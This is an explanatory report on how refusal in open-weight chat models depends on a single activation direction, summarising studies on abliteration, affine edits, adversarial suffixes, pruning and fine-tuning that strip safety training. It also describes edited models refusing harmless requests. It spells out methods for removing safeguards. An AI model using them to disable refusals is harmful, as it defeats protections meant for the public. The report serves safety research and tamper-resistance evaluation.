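# Safety as a removable direction in language models, and which safety interventions survive activation edits

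## What an activation edit is and why it matters for safety

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions, and usually to refuse some requests, such as one for help making a bomb. The model produces each reply through many steps of arithmetic, and anyone who runs it on their own machine can change the intermediate numbers before they are turned into words. Such a change is called an activation edit. This report is about which kinds of safety training still work when users can make these edits.

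*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it from refusing. This removal is commonly called abliteration. By May 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Besides training a model to refuse, developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or build safety into that data from the start (safety pretraining). Deleting a direction may not undo either.

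### How a transformer builds its activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 in Gemma 7B, a small Google model). In each layer, an attention step computes an update for each token from its own vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, so the start of a sentence can affect the end. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, computes a second update from the token's own vector alone.

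Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds to it. If x(l) stands for a token's vector at the start of layer l, then, in the notation of Arditi and colleagues slightly simplified,

y(l) = x(l) + Attention(l)

x(l+1) = y(l) + MLP(l)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities, outputs a token, appends it to the input, and repeats the computation.

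This design matters for safety because layers pass information to one another only through the stream. If an early layer detects that a request concerns explosives, that can affect a layer twenty layers later only if some trace of it is in the stream. Someone who can edit the stream can therefore block the information without knowing which parts of the network added it or which parts would use it.

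### Concepts as directions

Meaning in an activation seems to lie along directions that combine many entries, and a single entry rarely means anything on its own. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the modern idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same step led from the masculine word to the feminine one in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases and holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to thousands of sliders, where each activation has a position on every one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version in which an activation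 h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form has counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, but for the same reason it supports few conclusions. For example, finding a direction for sentiment in one model is not evidence that another model has a direction for refusal. The result can also depend on how a researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours" with 99 percent accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis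 is a family of hypotheses.

None of this refutes the narrower claim about refusal, which is that in certain models one behaviour depends on one direction, or a few. A correlation between a direction and a behaviour is weak evidence for this, because the direction may play no part in producing the behaviour. Changing the direction and observing what the model does is better evidence. In the survey's best-known example, researchers strengthened a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Removing a direction is the same kind of test in reverse.

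### Removing a direction by projection

The edit itself is school geometry. Take a toy activation with three entries, h = (5, 5, 2), and a direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The direction has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To find how far h extends along r, multiply the two entry by entry and add:

r · h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7

So h contains seven units of r. Subtract them:

h′ = h − (r · h) r = (5, 5, 2) − (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

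The result has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This subtraction is called directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues apply it to every activation as the model runs, so that the component cannot return in a later layer. The opposite edit adds some multiple of r, which pushes the activation further along the direction. For convenience, researchers call a direction the refusal direction when removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), an earlier post on the same work, makes no claim about what the direction represents and allows that it might stand for "harm" or "danger".

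Ablation removes refusal without altering other concepts only to the extent that those concepts don't overlap with r. The third entry of the toy activation didn't change, like anything at right angles to r. But if some harmless concept lay along (1, 0, 0), the same subtraction would turn it into (0.64, −0.48, 0), which has four fifths of the original length and points in a different direction.

The edit can also be made permanent by subtracting the r component once from the matrices each layer uses to write to the stream, instead of from the activations each time. Arditi and colleagues show that the two edits are mathematically equivalent. The altered weights run like any other model's, so abliterated models can circulate as ordinary downloads.

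Ablation doesn't add knowledge to a model. If an ablated model gives a correct and detailed answer to a question it used to refuse, its weights already contained what it needed to produce that answer. Ablation is therefore useful even to people who don't want the answers, because it helps them distinguish a model that refuses to use what it learned from one that never learned it.

### Why chat models refuse

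Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. The resulting base model will continue almost any text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably.

Refusal training belongs to the second stage. In its simplest form, it trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, which makes such replies more probable. Another method, preference optimisation, uses comparisons between replies to shift the model towards the preferred ones. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied include some trained with each method. WXXI News describes "legions of workers" instructing models when and how to refuse. The trained models still comply with some harmful requests and refuse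 some innocent ones.

Refusal training changes whether a model answers, but it does not push the model to lose the knowledge of chemistry or programming that an answer would draw on. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this difficulty in explaining why many researchers now look to the pretraining data instead.

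### Who can make the edit

To change a model's activations, a person must run the model, which requires its weights, the learned numbers that fill its matrices. Developers of open-weight models publish these weights. Someone who uses a hosted model through a website or programming interface only sends and receives text, and only the host can access the activations. SC Media, a security trade outlet, reports on a service that sells access to open-weight models with the guardrails already removed, so people can use an edited model without being able to edit one.

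Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort safeguards into limits on what a model is capable of, training that makes it refuse, controls around it such as content filters, and rules about who may use it. Publishing the weights removes the last two, because a user running the model at home can leave the filter off and the developer has no account to suspend. The developer also can't withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues note that when a 2025 update made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI reverted to the previous version, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The remaining safeguards are capability limits and refusal training, and an activation edit targets refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that open and closed models can both have safeguards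 that refuse harmful requests, but those of open-weight models are much easier to remove.

Activation edits work differently from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak changes only the input, so it can also work on hosted models, but someone has to find an effective prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that no one can search all possible inputs, so the worst behaviour a tester provokes by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. They propose also testing models under direct changes to activations and weights.

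Further fine-tuning is a different method that needs examples and a training run, and it can add new material to the model as well as bring out what is already there. It also works on some closed models, because some companies let customers fine-tune the models they host. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an open-weight case and a closed one: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, and Zhan and colleagues stripped a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning is a more powerful attack than ablation. Che and colleagues found that it could undo leading methods of "unlearning", which try to delete dangerous knowledge after training, within 16 steps. A model that survives ablation is therefore not necessarily tamper-proof. A failure under ablation is stronger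 evidence about a model's robustness, because ablation is such a crude edit.

Developers seldom publish tests of either kind. Casper and colleagues write that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include nothing about tampering. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

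Testing whether a safety intervention holds requires scoring the model's answers. The refusal rate is the share of responses that a judge labels as refusals, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge labels as harmful. The judge may be a person, another model, or a rule that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

A model can answer a harmful request without giving any useful help, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests, and ablation cuts the refusals from 95 to 5. Of the 95 answers the ablated model gives, 20 contain something a wrongdoer could use and 75 are vague, wrong or gibberish. The refusal rate is 5 percent and the attack success rate is 20 percent. A judge that checks only for refusals would report an attack success rate of 95 percent.

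Such judges are common. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) audited its own yes-or-no jailbreak judge and found that on harmful prompts, the jailbreak rate it reported matched one minus the refusal rate to within 0.01 on all four models. The judge also reported a jailbreak for 61 to 70 percent of plainly benign prompts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent by keyword matching and 2.7 percent according to a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. They note that disagreement between judges doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, but when they reviewed 50 responses from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English, which is fairly strong evidence against the keyword score.

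Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people rate 1,361 responses and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. The scoring rule they propose instead is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing in it. The reasoning is that harm takes both willingness and capability. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the two apart, multiplying the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

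The two rates can also differ in the other direction. The phrase-matching rule that Arditi and colleagues used for refusals counts a response that apologises and then helps anyway as a refusal, which is one reason to have a second model judge harmfulness separately, as they did. A success rate that counts the best of many attempts is also not comparable with one that counts a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1 percent chance per attempt grows to about 60 percent over 90 attempts.

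*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes any judge as approximating an ideal verdict, and most jailbreaking studies take that verdict to be about refusal. For activation edits, the choice between measuring refusal and measuring harmful answers can reverse a conclusion. A model that never learned the dangerous material might, after ablation, refuse almost nothing and still give almost no harmful answers. The safety intervention would then have failed completely as measured by refusal rate but held as measured by attack success rate.

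## How one direction was found to control refusal

Arditi and colleagues first tried to trace a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) that together produce a refusal. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview they posted in April 2024, they found the rough outlines of a circuit but gained little insight from it. So they turned to the coarser question of what information passes through the residual stream between the point where the model reads a harmful request and the point where it writes a refusal.

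The hypothesis was that all kinds of harmful request trigger refusal through a single feature. A request for malware and a request for a racist pamphlet have little in common on the surface, and the early layers must process them differently, but both would end up raising this feature, which would then trigger the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests of all kinds, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

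Other researchers had already found some support for the second prediction. According to the preview, Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction to the activations of Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, in 2023 and raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They didn't report whether they could get the model to answer harmful ones. Rimsky and colleagues could push a model's answers to multiple-choice questions towards or away from refusal, but the same edit didn't stop the model from refusing when it wrote freely.

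### The difference in means

To find a candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. Then they averaged the activations in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

d = m(harmful) − m(harmless)

The difference in means, d, is the harmful average minus the harmless average. Suppose, in a toy model with three-entry activations, that the harmful average is (5, 5, 2) and the harmless average is (3.2, 2.6, 2). Then d = (1.8, 2.4, 0), which has length 3. Dividing d by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction used in the earlier toy ablation. The harmful average extends 7 units along r and the harmless average extends 4. The gap of 3 equals the length of d, so d gives both the direction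 in which the two averages differ and the distance between them.

Averaging works because most of what is specific to one request cancels out over many. The systematic differences between the two sets remain, and some of them may have nothing to do with refusal. For example, if the harmful requests were shorter or used the word "write" more often, d would slightly reflect that too.

A direction found by comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones may reflect differences other than refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, report that a classifier using only word frequencies could separate a standard collection of harmful requests from a standard collection of ordinary instructions with a score of 0.992 out of 1. Arditi and colleagues drew on both collections. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, instead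 groups prompts by how the model responded, subtracting the average activation over prompts it didn't refuse from the average over prompts it refused. This brings the contrast closer to the behaviour, but refused prompts are still mostly harmful, so it can't fully separate refusal from harmfulness either.

### Choosing one vector by its effects

Each combination of layer and token position near the end of the prompt gives a different d, so a single model can produce hundreds of candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing each one on prompts they had not used to compute it. Removing a good candidate had to reduce refusal of harmful requests while leaving the model's behaviour on harmless requests largely unchanged, and adding it had to cause the model to refuse harmless requests.

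These tests address much of the worry about word choice. A direction that only tracked request length would separate the two sets of requests, but removing it would probably not make the model explain how to commit fraud.

Selecting a direction by its effects can also mislead, because the best of hundreds of candidates will suppress refusal on the prompts used to select it but may not do so on others. Arditi and colleagues checked for this by evaluating the selected direction on fresh prompts. In the preview, they selected directions only by the effect of removing them. Adding those directions still induced refusal, which the selection did not guarantee, so this result was an accidental check on the method.

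### Removal and addition in 13 models

The paper tests two edits. One is the directional ablation already described, h′ = h − (r · h) r. The other adds the full difference in means to the activations of all tokens, but only at the layer where Arditi and colleagues measured it:

h′ = h + d

Adding d at its original length moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. In the toy example, (3.2, 2.6, 2) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (5, 5, 2). Adding it at one layer is enough because it stays in the running sum unless something cancels it. The permanent weight edit is equivalent to ablation because the stream is the sum of the model's matrices' outputs to it. If none of those outputs has a component along r, no activation does either.

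Arditi and colleagues applied the edits to 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories such as disinformation, fraud and malware, and tested addition on 100 harmless instructions. They checked replies for refusal phrases and also used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, to score the replies to the harmful instructions.

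Both predictions held in all 13 models. After ablation, the models stopped refusing most of the harmful instructions and produced many replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. That label is a limited measure, since a reply can be labelled unsafe even if the steps it gives would not work.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions they had previously answered. In one example from the preview, someone asks Gemma 7B for a list of five books on machine learning, and the edited model replies that providing one "would be unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification matters in education, it warns that gamification can be addictive. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked these examples, but the examples show that the edited model can make up reasons for refusing that fit the topic, rather than just repeat a stock phrase. They suggest that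 the refusal feature starts a refusing mode that lasts for many tokens.

### A replication in October 2026

Most of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, but Lee, Lee and colleagues ran the same test on four others as a preliminary check in their paper on fine-tuning attacks. They estimated a refusal direction in each model and tested its removal on separate prompts. The models refused 92 to 99 percent of harmful requests before the edit and 2 to 6 percent with the direction ablated at every layer. Ablating a random direction did not change the refusal rates.

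Removing a random direction is a good control for the possibility that editing every activation in a network might disrupt refusal, whatever the edit removes. But it is a weak control for the possibility that removing any large component would disrupt refusal. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts for only about 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, so removing it hardly changes the activation. The refusal direction can account for much more. A stricter control would remove some other direction with an equally large component and check that refusal survives.

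The result also concerns only refusal, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the ablated models' answers were harmful. The test only works on models that already refuse harmful prompts. They excluded Mistral 7B from their main experiments because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of them even without an attack.

### Effects on other abilities

We would learn much less about how refusal works from an edit that stopped refusals by damaging the whole model. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the edited models' knowledge and reasoning on the standard benchmarks MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The edit barely changed the scores, and for all models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the changes were within the range expected from chance.

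The exception was TruthfulQA, on which the edited models were consistently less accurate. Its questions tempt people to repeat popular falsehoods, and Arditi and colleagues note that some come close to subjects a model might refuse, such as conspiracies and stereotypes. The drop is small, but it suggests that r affects more than the decision to refuse, perhaps by also making the model more careful about dubious claims in ordinary answers.

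### The system prompt makes a large difference in one model

The edit worked better in some settings than in others. Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanently edited models on HarmBench, a benchmark that scores whether a reply carries out the harmful request. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without |
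|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

The edited Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to less than a quarter of the 159 test requests with its system prompt, and to about four fifths without it. Qwen gave harmful answers to seven more requests with its system prompt than without it, a difference that could easily be noise.

The content of the prompts probably explains the difference. Llama-2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains little more than a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. An ablated model can still follow instructions, including instructions not to write harmful content. Two models aren't enough to settle this, because they may also differ in how closely they follow system prompts in general. However, the preview describes a 2024 study by Zheng and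 colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, system prompts didn't much alter how activations separate harmful from harmless requests, but shifted the activations in another direction that influenced refusal more directly.

Someone who runs the model at home can simply delete the system prompt, but the prompt's effect matters more for the scientific claim. If a model can still follow an instruction to decline harmful requests after the edit has removed r from every activation, then r isn't the only way that model can come to refuse. An attack success rate measured under one system prompt can also be a very poor estimate of how an edited model behaves under another.

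### How an adversarial suffix suppresses the direction

The evidence so far comes from artificial edits to the model. Editing a direction might control refusal even if that direction isn't what varies when refusal fails in an unedited model. The paper's analysis of adversarial suffixes addresses this possibility. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search and usually meaningless to a reader, that stops a model from refusing a harmful request when added to the end of it. Like other jailbreaks, a suffix changes only the prompt, so any change inside the model comes from processing the new text.

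Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They measured how closely the activation at the end of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. It stayed high when they appended a random suffix of the same length to the harmful requests, but fell to about the level of harmless requests when they appended the adversarial suffix.

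With the adversarial suffix present, the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt contributed far less. They also attended less to the tokens of the request and more to those of the suffix. This suggests that the suffix draws the heads' attention away from the request, so they no longer carry forward the evidence of harm that usually activates the refusal direction.

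Zou and colleagues had earlier found that jailbreak suffixes made Vicuna refuse less often, but that their harmfulness directions still classified the requests accurately. So Vicuna's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when its behaviour no longer did. If the same holds in Qwen, the direction Arditi and colleagues found is closer to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of harm. But the two results come from different models and different extraction methods, and the suffix analysis covers only one suffix on one small model. The analysis also doesn't prove that the change in attention causes the drop in the refusal direction that accompanies it.

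### What removal and addition establish

Ablation tests whether the component along r is necessary for refusal. If the model mostly stops refusing when that component is removed, it needed the component to refuse those requests. Adding d tests sufficiency, because if the model then refuses a harmless request, the extra component was enough to cause the refusal. Together, the tests show that, in these models and on these kinds of prompt, changing this one component changes whether the model refuses.

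Neither test shows which concept the direction represents. Suppose r represented "this request is dangerous", and later layers used that information to produce a refusal. Removing r would stop refusals and adding it would cause them. The same would happen if r represented "begin with an apology", or a mixture of features with no name in English, because in each case r would help produce the refusal.

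In the October 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues removed the direction only from a chosen layer onward. Refusal disappeared at every starting layer they tried, even when they edited only the last one. After the last layer, the model only converts the final activation into scores for the next token, so the component along r must be raising the scores of words that open a refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that r represents only danger, though r could represent one thing in the middle of the network and have another effect at the end.

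Whether the direction is sufficient to produce refusal also depends on the rest of the network. In the same paper, the researchers took models that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning and added the original refusal direction back into their activations. In a Llama model, the best version of this repair brought the refusal rate back to only 37 percent, compared with 92 percent before the fine-tuning. In a Qwen model, one version restored it to 98 percent, but the repaired model also refused 66 percent of plainly benign prompts, none of which the original model had refused. Adding the direction can make a model refuse without restoring its ability to judge when it should.

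Uniqueness is harder to establish than either property, as a simple hypothetical model shows. The model refuses whenever the sum of two separate components, a and b, exceeds 3.5. Harmful requests give a = 3 and b = 3, and harmless ones give a = 1 and b = 1.

| Condition | a | b | Sum | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Harmful, a removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Harmful, b removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
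| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Harmless, 2 added to a | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Harmless, 2 added to b | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Each component passes both tests, so a researcher who found either one could report it as necessary and sufficient for refusal. A second direction is easy to miss with the difference in means, because that method gives only one vector for each layer and token position.

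The preview gives another argument for a single dimension, based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It reports that from the middle layers on, the first of these directions alone separates harmful from harmless activations, and that after a certain layer this direction coincides with the difference in means. The preview calls this strong evidence that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace, but that seems overstated, because a data set made up of two contrasting groups will often vary most along the line between them, whatever else the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Later work, covered in a separate section, finds several directions that each control refusal.

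The tests also don't show that other models share the structure. Thirteen models from five families are a broad sample for this kind of research, but all are transformers with published weights, trained in broadly similar ways. Arditi and colleagues couldn't test proprietary models, and they say in the preview that the finding might not hold for larger future models or for models trained by different methods. Developers could also change the structure on purpose, for instance by training a model to refuse while its activations are being ablated. Arditi and colleagues present their result as proof that such a direction exists, and acknowledge that there may be better ways to extract it.

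### Resetting to the harmless average instead of zero

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, but nothing in a transformer guarantees that zero corresponds to no tendency to refuse. In the toy example, the average component along r is 4 for harmless requests and 7 for harmful ones. Ablation sets both to 0, which is farther from the harmless average than 7 is, so the later layers may receive activations unlike any they received in training.

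Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose resetting the component to its harmless average. A linear function of a vector gives zero when the vector is zero, while an affine function may also include a constant. Their claim is that the strength of refusal is an affine function of the activation, so the point that counts as "no refusal" has to be measured. In the notation used here, their edit is

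h′ = h − (r · h) r + (r · m(harmless)) r + αd

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third adds back the average component along r from harmless requests. The last adds a chosen multiple α of the difference in means. With α = 0, every edited activation has the harmless average along r, and with α = 1 it has the harmful average. Marshall and colleagues derive the formula from these two conditions, which together fix the constant and the length of the added vector.

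Applied to the toy harmful average, (5, 5, 2), with α = 0, the edit first subtracts 7 units of r and then restores 4:

h′ = (5, 5, 2) − 7r + 4r = (3.2, 2.6, 2)

The result equals the harmless average because the two averages in this example differ only along r. Plain ablation would have given (0.8, −0.6, 2). If the harmless average had no component along r, the third term would be zero and the two edits would be identical. This may be why plain ablation works well in many models.

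Plain addition is limited because it shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Adding d moves a harmless activation from 4 to 7, but it also moves a harmful one from 7 to 10. Subtracting d moves the harmful one down to 4 and the harmless one down to 1. No single shift gives both the same value. The affine edit does give them the same value, so α should determine whether the model refuses, regardless of the prompt.

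Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, using another language model to judge refusals. In their Llama 3 8B example, the model answers both a request for career advice and a request for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) under the affine edit at α = 0, and refuses both at α = 1. With plain addition at α = 0, it still refuses the botnet request. This difference is partly due to the setup, since adding zero times a vector changes nothing, but across a range of settings the models also responded more similarly to harmful and harmless prompts under the affine edit.

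The clearest case for the correction comes from RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token as a transformer does. When Marshall and colleagues applied directional ablation to a chat version of it, the output collapsed into digits and fragments of words. With the affine edit, the same model began a coherent answer to the harmful request. They inspected the activations and concluded that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. The result shows that plain ablation can fail because of the choice of zero, and that refusal may still be removable along the same direction when it does. This is only one recurrent model, so it doesn't show that recurrent networks in general need the correction.

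A model that produces nonsense after ablation neither refuses nor gives usable harmful answers. Its low attack success rate alone would make it look as though its safety training had survived, when the edit had only broken the model. Running the affine edit as well would help to distinguish a broken model from one whose safety training survived.

The correction doesn't give complete control over refusal. Marshall and colleagues got the best results with α slightly below 0 or slightly above 1, although 0 and 1, which correspond to the averages, should have been enough if the account were exact. In some models, none of the edits they tried fully controlled refusal. A more thorough method of erasing linear information about a concept didn't improve the results and often made them worse. They suggest that the difference in means may be a flawed estimate of the right vector, or that refusal may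 depend partly on information that no linear edit removes.

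## Why safety training leaves refusal in a small part of the model

Removing one direction stops many chat models from refusing, but this doesn't explain why safety training produces such models. Harmful requests cover many subjects, and training could in principle change the model differently for each one. Several studies have examined what safety training changes in a model's weights, activations and outputs. Most date from 2024 and used models that were small even then or have since been superseded, so their figures may not hold for current models.

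### Bypassing a toxic capability in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training stops a model from writing toxic text that it learned to write in pretraining. They looked at swearing and insults in GPT-2 medium, a small model that predates chat models.

They started from the MLP, the second step in each layer. Its output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

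MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The function σ lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so the better the activation x matches the pattern kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found several vectors vᵢ that raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them during generation made the model's text less toxic.

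They then trained the model against toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights, including the toxic vectors, barely changed. But tiny changes to many vectors in earlier layers together shifted the activations in a consistent direction. The shifted activations matched the toxic kᵢ less well, so the layers added less of the toxic vᵢ.

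To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues enlarged seven of the toxic kᵢ without retraining the model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the edit. Training had left the capability in place and shifted the activations to avoid it. They suspect this happens because preference training usually penalises departures from the original model, which would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones.

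This experiment shows that a very small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. But GPT-2 doesn't refuse requests, so we can't conclude from the experiment that refusal works the same way.

### A weight change that responds to unsafe requests

For refusal, a bypass must also be selective, since a chat model should still answer harmless requests. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this selectivity in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input paired a task with an object, such as "design" with "bomb" or "design" with "cycle". Only some combinations counted as unsafe, so the model had to consider both parts. It learned to output a single "null" token in place of a refusal. Jain and colleagues compared three kinds of safety training (training on refusals, DPO and unlearning) and repeated some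 measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

In the artificial language and in the Llama models, safety training separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, most clearly in the later layers. To find out why, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights of an MLP matrix from the new ones:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

In the artificial setup, this difference had a much larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones, for which the effect was close to zero. Its output also lay mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used. A simplified version shows how this could create a refusal direction. Suppose ΔW measures how far an activation a extends along one direction v and outputs that many units of another direction u:

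ΔW a = (v · a) u

If v · a is 0 for safe requests and 3 for unsafe ones, the change has no effect on safe requests and adds 3u to the activations for unsafe ones. Later layers can then use u as a signal to refuse, so erasing u removes that signal.

The real ΔW had several such directions, but the resulting activations were still concentrated. After safety training, one direction accounted for nearly 62 percent of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12 percent among safe ones. Jain and colleagues also added different multiples of ΔW to the original weights. Larger multiples separated the clusters further, and multiples above one, which exceed the change made by training, made models trained on refusals more resistant to jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding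 that adding an adversarial suffix to prompts for Qwen reduced activation along the refusal direction.

The artificial language may exaggerate the concentration because every unsafe input had the same correct output, the null token. That shared output could itself push unsafe activations in one direction. Jain and colleagues chose it to imitate the repetitive refusals of real chat models.

### How few weights refusal depends on

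Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B that matter for refusing but not for much else. They scored each weight by

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight|

Researchers scored each weight by approximating how much worse the model would become at producing a given set of responses if that weight were set to zero. They computed the score once for refusals and once for ordinary answers, then deleted the weights that were important only for refusals. Deleting less than 3 percent of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 percent.

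Wei and colleagues also tried reducing the rank of the model's matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix's outputs can span. Matrices in the 7B model have up to 4,096 of these directions, and removing fewer than 100, about 2.5 percent, also broke refusal. One such edit raised attack success under normal use from zero to 71 percent, while average accuracy on six standard benchmarks stayed at 0.58. However, they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these success rates only measure refusal.

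Removing refusals without breaking the model required sparing the weights that ordinary answers need. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores without sparing these, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the single most important rank for refusals reduced it to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six benchmarks have two options per question and the other three usually have four, so these models had stopped refusing because they had more or less stopped working. Even the 3 percent result only guarantees accuracy above 0.5, and a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase almost two fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

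Information about whether a request was harmful was spread much more widely than these weights. In the 7B model, more than half of the 1,024 attention heads each carried enough information for a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95 percent accuracy. Pruning the heads with the most accurate classifiers was less effective at stopping refusals than deleting the selected weights. So a model can carry information about harm in many places but depend on far fewer to refuse.

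In one test, Wei and colleagues froze the 48 percent of weights most important for refusal and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate reached 94 percent, the same as with nothing frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the original safety mechanism. The 3 percent figure therefore estimates how few weights someone needs to delete to remove refusal from two 2023 models, and freezing those weights would not have kept the models safe.

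### The first few tokens of the answer

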